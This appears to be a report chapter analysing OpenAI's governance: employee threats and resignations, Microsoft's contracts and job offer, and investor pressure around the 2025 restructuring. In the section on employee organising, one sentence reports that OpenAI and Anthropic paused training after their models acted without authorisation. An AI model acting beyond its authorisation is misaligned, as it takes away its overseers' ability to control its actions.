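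Satya Nadella testified in 2026 that he had been "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", as quoted in The American Bazaar. He knew what Microsoft was offering them and was in touch with Altman throughout, so his fear is some evidence that the threat was serious. But he was no better able than the directors to know whether the employees who signed had firmly decided to leave. He also had a reason to stress the danger in court, because Microsoft was a defendant.

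Probably well under 747 people would actually have left. Signing was easy, most people's wealth depended on OpenAI's survival, and at least one signatory was trying to keep her colleagues from going to Microsoft. But far more than a handful would probably have left, since staff had an open offer from Microsoft and several rivals were recruiting them. In the model with a guaranteed job, if staff had expected just over 40%, or about 310 people, to leave, the others would have followed. The directors had to decide whether to risk a mass departure without being able to measure that risk, and Sutskever's surprise at the staff's reaction suggests that they had not prepared for it.

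### Whether the same power can serve caution

Employees could in principle use the same threat to make a company more careful, for example by saying they will resign if executives override an oversight board's order to hold back a model. The safety protests of 2024 and 2026 took other forms.

In 2024 people left OpenAI one or a few at a time. Sutskever and Leike left in May, and Schulman had moved to Anthropic by August. Murati and two research leaders announced their departures on the same day in September, but Altman described the departures as amicable and uncoordinated. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, claimed that half of the company's safety staff had left within several months (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). Not all of these people left over safety. Sutskever testified that he wanted to pursue a new idea at a new company.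 Leike, however, publicly criticised OpenAI's leadership after he quit, and Campbell told the jury she believed OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety.

The exits seem to have done little to restrain the company. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team that Sutskever and Leike had led and, according to Aschenbrenner, dropped a public promise to devote 20% of its computing to that team's work. By September it was seeking new investment at a reported valuation of $150 billion, up from $86 billion ten months earlier. OpenAI had also made speaking out expensive. Aschenbrenner says he gave up equity worth nearly a million dollars because he would not sign an agreement restricting what he could say.

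The departures of 2026 drew far more attention. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned, stating publicly, "Neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of what he had said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as intended.

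*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public concern about AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown themselves. Coxon's influence came from information rather than the loss of his labour. Anthropic could manage without one engineer, but it could not easily dismiss a warning that its own alignment lead had endorsed. This kind of leverage works through the public and governments, so it is slower and less certain than a threat of mass resignation, and agreements like the one Aschenbrenner refused can suppress it.

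In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, asked researchers to quit. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all better access to information and resources. He also offers an alternative in LawZero, his nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. But he was asking individuals to examine their consciences and move to better work. A threat needs a demand that the company can meet to keep its staff, and he made none. LawZero also made no offer like Microsoft's in 2023, which promised a job to everyone at OpenAI.

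Employees who leave separately put less pressure on a company than a joint threat does, largely because the company can absorb their exits. If ten of 770 employees leave in the invented example, staying is still worth about 99 to everyone else, so nobody follows. Once those ten have gone, the company also has no reason to make concessions to them. Under a joint threat, the company could lose hundreds of people at once, but it can still keep them by making concessions.

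Employees have organised on a large scale since 2023. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google staff, including directors and vice-presidents, had signed a petition against letting the military use the company's Gemini models in classified operations. In July, more than 1,300 people across the leading labs, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Nearly twice as many people signed it as signed the OpenAI letter, but they were spread over several companies. Nolan links the July letter and the wider alarm to steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. The incidents were themselves a reason to pause, so it is hard to say how much the letter influenced the companies. As Nolan describes it, the letter called for action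 but did not threaten resignations.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported unease among staff that might support stronger action. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios in November that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Researchers feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

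These employees don't agree on what to ask for. Some think the problem can be fixed, some would keep the strongest models inside the company, and some would stop training new ones. OpenAI's staff in 2023 had a demand that the board could meet in an afternoon, and everyone could see whether it had. Their managers also helped them organise, whereas a campaign for caution would often oppose the managers. Because the Axios sources spoke anonymously, a worried researcher can't tell how many colleagues would also leave.

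Employees also have a financial reason not to demand a halt to a major model. The successful threat in 2023 revived the share sale, but a successful demand for a halt would probably reduce the value of the signatories' own stakes, at a time when Anthropic has just listed its shares and OpenAI is preparing to. If only one lab's staff forced a halt, its competitors might carry on, and any that hired the people leaving would benefit. A threat made across several labs would avoid much of this problem, and the July letter shows that employees can at least collect signatures on that scale.

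When safety-minded researchers resign one by one, they also make a later joint threat harder to organise, because the people most likely to sign it have already left. Researchers who want to influence their employer by withholding their labour may do better to stay for now and agree with colleagues, including the engineers who train the models, on exactly what would make them all leave.

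## Microsoft's leverage through computing, licences and job offers

The staff's threat to leave OpenAI was believable largely because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Microsoft could put them to work quickly because it already ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and held a licence to those models. It had obtained both by contract, without a board seat or a say in who led the company.

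### The contracts from 2019 to 2026

Judge Gonzalez Rogers summarised the early contracts in her January 2026 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Neither side disputed the facts in her summary. The main contract was a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, which the companies signed in July 2019 and amended in 2021 and 2023. The charity signed it alongside the business, so its terms bound the charity directly. The two companies renegotiated their terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026. OpenAI (2025) published the October terms, and Microsoft (2026) published a shorter list of the April terms.

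| Agreement | Money | Computing | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and can receive up to $20 billion | Microsoft builds a supercomputer and becomes the only cloud supplier | Exclusive right to sell one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion more, for up to $12 billion | More supercomputing capacity | Wider commercial rights |
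| January 2023 | $10 billion more, for up to $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | More supercomputing capacity | Wider rights again |
| October 2025 | A stake of about 27% replaces the capped returns | OpenAI agrees to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Models and products until 2032, even after artificial general intelligence |
| April 2026 | OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |

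The first three caps add up to $92 billion, the return that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected to its board in January 2023. The cap for the 2019 investment is 20 times the money Microsoft put in, according to the ruling, which is a better source than the Fletcher School for this figure; the school reported 100 times.

### One supplier of computing

In its early years OpenAI changed cloud suppliers easily. It ran its research on Amazon's cloud until 2016, when Altman negotiated what he called a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft. A year later Microsoft declined to supply the computing for a much larger project, a system that would play the video game Dota 2, so OpenAI took the work to Google. According to GeekWire, Kevin Scott complained in an internal email that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips.

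In 2019, OpenAI made Microsoft the exclusive cloud supplier to both its charity and its business. Within six months, the two companies had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. OpenAI would have found it hard to leave even without the exclusivity clause, since few other companies could have had a comparable machine ready.

The ruling doesn't specify how much of Microsoft's investment came in cash and how much as credit for Azure. Credit would have tied OpenAI more tightly to Microsoft, because no other supplier accepts it. But while Microsoft was OpenAI's only permitted supplier, any cash OpenAI spent on cloud computing also went back to Microsoft.

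By early 2023 OpenAI had no computing to spare. Altman texted Nadella that "we are just so out of capacity", and soon afterwards reported that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people. Even a modest slowdown in new capacity from Microsoft would have forced OpenAI to choose between serving customers and training its next model, and a complete cutoff would have stopped both.

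Neither GeekWire's account of more than 200 documents nor the press coverage of Nadella's testimony records a threat to do this in November 2023. Carrying out such a threat would have hurt Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that he spent part of the crisis reassuring customers that their services would continue, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Still, the directors presumably understood that whoever they chose to run OpenAI would need Microsoft's cooperation to expand.

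There is better evidence of Microsoft influencing OpenAI in ordinary times. Murati testified that in 2022 the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told her that the company needed to reach it to keep Microsoft's investment coming. In response, OpenAI changed its priorities and expanded its sales operation, without Microsoft needing a vote.

### A licence to the models

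Microsoft's first licence, in 2019, covered one model for one year. It barred OpenAI from releasing that model as open source during the year, even though the charity's founders had hoped to share their technology openly. By 2023 Microsoft had an "exclusive" licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell it too. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Microsoft also obtained "know-how".

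Nadella told the jury that these agreements gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property, not control of the company. Musk's lawyers contested that distinction, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Nadella is right about the law, but the licence meant that Microsoft could keep selling products based on existing models even if OpenAI collapsed. Musk's lawyer asked him about a podcast interview in which he had said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied "We have agency" and said he had been talking about the technology, which would not vanish if OpenAI imploded.

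The licence also weakened the charity's best means of keeping staff, its control of the model weights. A team moving to Microsoft would have joined a company that already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the chips to run it.

Microsoft could also acquire skills by having its staff work alongside OpenAI's researchers, since colleagues can learn a good deal of what a researcher knows. The 2023 agreement let Microsoft place 20 engineers inside OpenAI over the first three years, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Piedmont Exedra adds that Microsoft would later be entitled to one embedded employee for every ten OpenAI employees. That would have meant 77 people in November 2023, when OpenAI had about 770 employees.

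In October 2025 OpenAI announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which suggests that earlier terms had limited its freedom to do so. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If such a limit applied in 2023, it might have helped the board, because the directors could have objected that Microsoft had no right to hire OpenAI's staff and continue the same research. There is no sign that they tried, and a court case would have taken far longer than the five days in which they were losing control of OpenAI.

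### The exclusion for artificial general intelligence

The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. The charity's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, so it could in principle cut off OpenAI's largest investor from future models.

They could not have used this power in November 2023. Few people would have accepted that OpenAI's models met the charter's definition, and Microsoft would have kept its rights to everything OpenAI had already built. Willison, a programmer who traced the clause's history on his blog, points out how hard it is to sign a contract that depends on knowing when someone has achieved AGI. The clause was more useful for keeping Microsoft unsure how long its access would last.

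Microsoft removed that uncertainty in two stages. Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. A verified declaration would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

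Luciano-Adams writes that the 2023 agreement already covered AGI. This is probably a mistake, because OpenAI described the inclusion of later models as new in October 2025, and Piedmont Exedra's report of the same day's testimony also dates the change to 2025.

### A veto without a vote

Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. This was true of the board, but Microsoft's 85% share of the investing partners' contributions let it block any of the Major Decisions. Its approval alone was also enough, so the smaller investors had no real say. Wetter accepted under cross-examination that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital and held effective approval rights over major transactions.

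He added that Microsoft had never rejected a request, according to GeekWire's report from the courtroom. That is weak evidence that the right was unimportant, because executives who need someone's consent usually find out beforehand what will be acceptable and request only that. Altman was keen to accommodate Microsoft. While negotiating the 2021 investment, he told its executives that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet".

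The directors could dismiss Altman on their own in November 2023, but Microsoft's veto limited what they could do afterwards. Several of the more drastic ways to end the crisis, such as the merger with Anthropic, required Microsoft's agreement, and Microsoft wanted either Altman back or his team. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent again for its 2025 restructuring.

### Microsoft RAI Inc.

Microsoft's offer to hire the staff did not depend on any contract with OpenAI. On the morning after the dismissal, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening, about 32 hours after the board told Altman he was fired, Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's top lawyer. Smith wrote that the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for responsible artificial intelligence), was done, and that Microsoft could file the papers as soon as Washington state's registry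 opened on Monday. Microsoft could then put capital into it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

Reports give two figures for the cost. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to absorb the team, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at trial offering up to $29 billion to bring over Altman and others. Most likely, $25 billion was an estimate and $29 billion a ceiling, although neither report breaks the sum down.

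Either figure is about twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI since 2019. Divided evenly among 770 people, it comes to $32 million to $38 million each, though a few very large holdings must account for much of the total. An offer of this size suggests that employees would have lost less by moving to Microsoft than the reports of matched salaries implied. They would still have held their vested stakes in OpenAI, but it would no longer have had a workforce. It is unclear how much staff knew about these sums in November 2023, and a promise to match equity could only have influenced people who had heard of it and believed it.

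### What Toner and Nadella said about the offer

Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's job offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the charity's mission. She said it "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats to leave together and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Her point about credibility is consistent with the hypothetical example of the guaranteed job.

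Her remark about the calculus is about how the directors reasoned. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, letting OpenAI collapse would have moved the work to a company with no duty to the mission. On this account, the directors gave way because holding out no longer served the purpose they had dismissed Altman for.

Ilya Sutskever gave a simpler reason at trial, saying he had reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called the reversal "a Hail Mary". The two explanations are compatible, but Sutskever apparently wanted to save the company, while Toner was concerned about where its work would continue.

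Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He described the job offer as a defensive move to stop the team from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. In his deposition he said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to go to Microsoft's competitors.

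These accounts mostly fit together, since Toner described the effect of the offer and Nadella his reasons for making it. Microsoft could sincerely have wanted to keep the team away from Google and still have given it a better alternative to its current job. Both witnesses also had a stake in their accounts, because Toner could attribute the board's defeat to an outside force and Nadella was answering a claim that Microsoft had helped Altman betray the charity.

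Nadella also claimed that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". This is harder to accept, because directors have less control over employees who all have a job waiting elsewhere. The claim makes sense only if he thought the board would regain control by bringing Altman back, and in that case the offer pushed the board towards the result he says he did not demand. He was also discussing possible new directors with Altman while the talks continued.

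Microsoft's job offer probably did more than any of its other actions to reverse the board's decision, but the company already had influence before making it. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, credited Nadella with holding the "trump cards" on the Sunday morning, before he had publicly announced that he would hire anyone.

### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

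Microsoft needed OpenAI too. In June 2019 Scott warned Microsoft's board that the company had "gaps in experience and talent" and that building its own programme would be slow and risky. By 2022 the dependence worried Nadella, who wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company.

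Nadella called the $10 billion investment a "one-way door" in his testimony, according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not afford one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it gave OpenAI scarce machines that its own researchers could have used. He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted access to the resulting technology as protection.

By Emerson's reasoning, this dependence should have given OpenAI considerable power over Microsoft, but the board held very little of that power. Microsoft needed OpenAI's existing models, which it had already licensed, and its future models, which only the researchers could build. The directors had the legal right to decide what happened to those future models, but once the researchers were ready to leave with Altman, OpenAI might never have built any. Microsoft's dependence strengthened Altman's position at the directors'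 expense because only he could offer it the team.

The dependence has since grown in money terms. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Corden (2026) cites analysis that around 70% of Microsoft's AI business still depends entirely on OpenAI. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, at more than $100 billion.

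### More suppliers since 2025

OpenAI no longer relies on one cloud company. Its exclusivity clause with Microsoft lapsed in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim new computing work before anyone else. Six days after that deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote early in 2026 that having several providers "gives us resilience and, critically, compute certainty".

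Microsoft kept some exclusive rights for a few months longer. A joint statement published by OpenAI in February 2026 confirmed that Azure was still the only cloud for stateless APIs, the basic connections through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. The April agreement ended this exclusivity. OpenAI's products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't or won't support them. The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments are capped at $38 billion.

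Microsoft has gone from OpenAI's only computing supplier to one of several. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI as of November. Oracle has about $300 billion of that, and Microsoft has $250 billion, roughly a third of the total. The count takes contracts at face value, and some of the figures are upper limits, so actual spending may be lower.

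This helps the charity somewhat. A board that dismissed the chief executive today would be less vulnerable to pressure from a single supplier, and Microsoft would find its 2023 offer much harder to repeat. The $25 billion to $29 billion it was ready to spend was about 30% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation at the time. The same proportion of the $852 billion valuation reported during the trial would be about $250 billion to $290 billion. This is a rough estimate, because the cost depends on how much of the staff's equity has yet to vest, but few companies could consider spending that much. A departing team could still split up among several employers.

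The company's managers benefit more because they negotiate with the suppliers and can play one off against another. By contrast, Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the charity before March 2026. If directors were thinking of replacing the managers, they would probably have to ask those same managers whether Oracle or Amazon would keep working with OpenAI under a new chief executive.

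Having more suppliers does little to help the charity stop or delay a model. Each supplier benefits when OpenAI uses more computing, so they would probably all oppose such a move. The commitments also put pressure on the board. They total $730 billion, about 36 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of a little over $20 billion. The company can meet them only by growing very quickly, which means selling new models. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would owe if the charity ordered a long pause.

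Microsoft's licence could also make it harder for a board to hold a model back, because the published terms leave open whether Microsoft could release a model after the charity had told OpenAI not to. The licence now covers models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase OpenAI did not define in its announcement. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft also had rights to some models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use.

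The renegotiations of 2025 and 2026 gave the company freedom to buy computing and sell its products elsewhere, while the charity's board lost the power to end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. That power was vague and hard to use, but no other term in the published agreements let the board, on its own judgement, take away something Microsoft needed.

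## How investors without votes put pressure on the board

Microsoft could withhold both money and computing power from OpenAI. The other investors could withhold only money, and by November 2023 most of them had already invested theirs. They had also signed away nearly every right that investors normally use to influence a board.

### What the investors had signed

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company, it said all investors and employees would have to accept that its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". It let only a minority of directors hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts (OpenAI, 2019). It was also willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

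In the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the company warned that it "would be wise" to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. This was only advice, and investors kept a right to a capped share of profits, which a donor would not have. But the terms they accepted made this right uncertain. The company's duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, it might never make a profit, and it could reinvest all its cash without owing investors anything.

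Investors without votes could not easily leave either. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed one of the companies through which people held their stakes. Members needed the company's consent to transfer a stake or withdraw. The manager, which the charity owned, decided when a tender offer would take place, at what price, and who could buy and sell. Altman signed the agreement for both the manager and the members.

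According to Fortune (2023), Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had mostly bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023 that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. The money went to the sellers, so these firms had no further payments to OpenAI that they could withhold. Microsoft could still withhold money because it had not yet delivered all of the $13 billion it had committed.

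### The campaign to bring Altman back

By Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft, Thrive, Tiger Global and other investors were working to reinstate him and replace the board. According to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (Mollman, 2023), they were already considering new directors, including Bret Taylor. Altman had told investors that he would want a new board and governance structure if he returned.

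Forbes had reported a more aggressive plan the day before. Slashdot's *OpenAI Investors Plot Last-Minute Push With Microsoft To Reinstate Sam Altman* quotes the Forbes report that venture firms were discussing how to work with Microsoft and senior employees. According to Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, the threats they had in mind were lawsuits and the withholding of computing resources. The sources were anonymous, and Microsoft apparently never threatened to withhold computing resources.

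Most of the pressure in the venture firms' plan would have come from others, since only Microsoft could withhold computing power and only the employees could walk out. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI might have had a legal case against Microsoft for cutting it off, but that Microsoft could have done serious damage first. The venture firms themselves could only threaten to sue, except for Thrive, which could also refuse to complete the pending purchase of employees' stakes.

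Investors could also have written down the value of their holdings without anyone's permission. Once Altman seemed to be joining Microsoft, they feared that OpenAI would become worthless, according to Beltran (2023). A write-down would not have cost the charity anything directly, but it might have discouraged the next buyer and given investors a loss to point to in court.

### How strong a lawsuit would have been

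Some investors considered suing the board, although they would probably have lost. *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, by Tong, Hu and Godoy, reported that they were taking legal advice on Monday 20 November.

OpenAI's investors would have struggled to show that the directors owed them much. The charity existed to benefit "humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to OpenAI's website (quoted in Carrier Management, 2023). Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Reuters that running the business through a limited liability company might insulate the directors further, because such a company can narrow its directors' obligations.

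Directors have wide latitude to make business decisions that turn out badly, even when they owe investors a duty of care. Weitzel thought investors would have a "weak case" and said, "You can fire visionary founders", as Apple did with Steve Jobs in the 1980s. Self-dealing would have been easier to challenge in court, but three of the four directors who dismissed Altman held no equity. The investors could have pointed to a large loss, though they had agreed in writing that the company might never make a profit.

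A lawsuit would also have taken months, and the settlement came the next night. The threat may still have worried the directors, because even a losing lawsuit can force people to hire lawyers and hand over private messages, as Musk's later did. But Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, thought at the time that employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists. The outcome fits that view, since the investors got Altman back and Taylor as chair, but the employees had asked for much the same.

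### Money with a deadline

The investors had a better opportunity when OpenAI next needed money. It expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from a group led by Thrive, at a valuation of $157 billion.

Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors in the round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish changing to a for-profit structure within two years. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, wrote that the investment would instead become debt. Under either version, OpenAI would have owed nearly twice its 2024 revenue if it missed the deadline.

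Investors wanted the change because the existing structure limited what their stakes were worth. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University says that, as a condition, they expected shares without a cap on profits and possibly seats on the board. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who advises on start-up funding, told Transformer for its article *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to them.

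SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, attached a shorter deadline to a much larger sum. According to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the two companies signed terms on 31 March 2025 under which SoftBank and its co-investors would invest up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. The first $10 billion would arrive in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances. The waterfall was the order in which profits flowed to investors, staff and the charity, and recapitalising meant replacing those claims with shares.

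OpenAI could not meet either deadline without Microsoft's consent, which it needed for any change to its structure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, confirmed in his deposition that the recapitalisation required this consent.

| Who could press | What OpenAI had to do | What refusal or failure would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in the October 2024 round | Restructure within two years | Owing $6.6 billion |
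| SoftBank and co-investors, March 2025 | Recapitalise by the end of 2025, with some leeway | Receiving $20 billion in total, not $40 billion |
| Microsoft | Obtain its consent to the new structure | Missing both deadlines |

If the charity's board had refused to restructure, OpenAI would have received $20 billion less from SoftBank and had to repay $6.6 billion. Together, this $26.6 billion was more than OpenAI's revenue for 2025. OpenAI might have survived, since half of SoftBank's money did not depend on the recapitalisation and other investors might have accepted the old terms at a lower price. GeekWire therefore overstates the case when it writes that the funding could not proceed without the conversion. But OpenAI would have had much less to spend on computing while it was trying to expand quickly.

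The board kept its legal right to refuse throughout, but it had presumably approved both funding deals, and each made a later refusal more expensive. Deciding which structure best served the mission had become partly a matter of how to cover the lab's costs.

In November 2023 the investors had to organise a campaign in a weekend and persuade the directors that their threat was serious. With a funding condition, both sides have already agreed on the penalty, and it takes effect unless the company acts. Nobody has to threaten the directors or even contact them, which also makes the pressure much harder for outsiders to notice.

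### Bargaining with Microsoft

SoftBank's deadline strengthened Microsoft's position, because a delay would cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. Microsoft had less reason to hurry, since it would keep its existing claim on OpenAI's profits if the talks failed, and part of that claim was due to grow by 20% a year. But it could not hold out indefinitely, because it did not want OpenAI to run short of money.

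Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Each estimate suited the bank's client. A capped claim is a larger share of a less valuable company, so a low valuation supported a bigger stake for Microsoft. For example, $92 billion would be 52% of $177 billion but only 26% of $353 billion.

On 11 September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a memorandum giving Microsoft 32.5% of OpenAI and allowing 45 days to settle the remaining terms. The SoftBank investment later diluted that stake to about 27%. In October, SoftBank's board approved its $22.5 billion share of the second instalment, which was still conditional (Fortune, 2025). The restructuring closed on 28 October, and SoftBank paid on 26 December. It then owned about 11% of OpenAI, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5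 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

### $92 billion for Microsoft, $6.08 billion for the charity

The Musk trial revealed how OpenAI would have divided its profits under the structure that these investors wanted to replace. Luciano-Adams reports that the charity had a cap, or "target redemption amount", of $6.08 billion, compared with $92 billion for Microsoft. OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target in full, and the charity would have received about 2.2% of that.

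David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, criticised this division. He said a charity can bring in investors to help attract talent, but "you have to be sure the nonprofit's economic interests are protected". Microsoft's target was 15 times the charity's, and Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had been 15 times as important. If it had, he said, "maybe they should have just done this without the nonprofit."

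The charity's target was small because the parties valued its intellectual property at only $60.8 million, although the research had attracted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. They allowed the charity a return of 100 times that valuation, the same multiple that OpenAI had offered its first investors in 2019. Microsoft's $92 billion target was only about seven times its $13 billion investment.

When Musk's lawyer wrote down the $92 billion figure and remarked "Not bad", Nadella emphasized the risk Microsoft had taken, replying, "You should write '92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" He pointed out that Microsoft had spent heavily beyond the $13 billion and had relied on a start-up for technology it could have developed itself.

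Risk justifies a high target for Microsoft, especially for the money it put in before ChatGPT. It doesn't explain the low value placed on the charity's research. It also doesn't fully explain the annual increases of 20% from 2025, which would have doubled Microsoft's target in about four years. Nadella could reply that Microsoft accepted those terms in January 2023, when nobody knew how profitable OpenAI would be.

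The comparison of $92 billion with $6.08 billion also leaves out the charity's most valuable right, its claim on everything above the targets. Suppose OpenAI had paid out $500 billion all at once under the 2023 terms. The first $275 billion would have met the targets, and the charity would have received the remaining $225 billion as well as its own $6 billion. But if every target had first grown by 20% a year for four years, the targets would have totaled about $570 billion, leaving no excess for the charity.

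In the restructuring, the charity exchanged these claims for a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion. The charity gave up the chance of a far larger sum if profits came quickly, but it no longer risked the targets becoming too large to meet. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how fast OpenAI's profits grow. The $275 billion excludes anything promised to investors who arrived after 2023.

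### What the investors did not get

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have given investors more than they eventually got. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would end the capped-profit structure, and Altman explored removing the charity's oversight of the business. Former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to intervene. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had heard from civic leaders and held "constructive dialogue" with both attorneys general.

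An OpenAI spokesman told Axios that the charity would appoint the new company's directors and control a majority of votes, however few shares it owned. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) also quotes Jill Horwitz, a lawyer who co-wrote *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, who doubted that this was enough. Horwitz asked how the charity's purpose would govern what the company does if the charity only appoints people and decides whether to go public. Her co-author Ellen Aprill warned that good rules still depend on directors doing their duty, and that "money is very enticing".

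The attorneys general could hold out more easily than the charity's board because they did not need SoftBank's money. The investors' deadlines gave the attorneys general more leverage, since a long legal dispute could have cost OpenAI $20 billion. The charity's directors also had a right to refuse, but they were responsible for the business that would have gone without the money.

The investors lost less than the reversal suggests. SoftBank's published condition covered how OpenAI divided its profits, not who controlled it, so OpenAI was able to leave the charity in control and still collect the full amount. Investors got shares with no cap on their value, the change that former employee Hedley and other critics had opposed.

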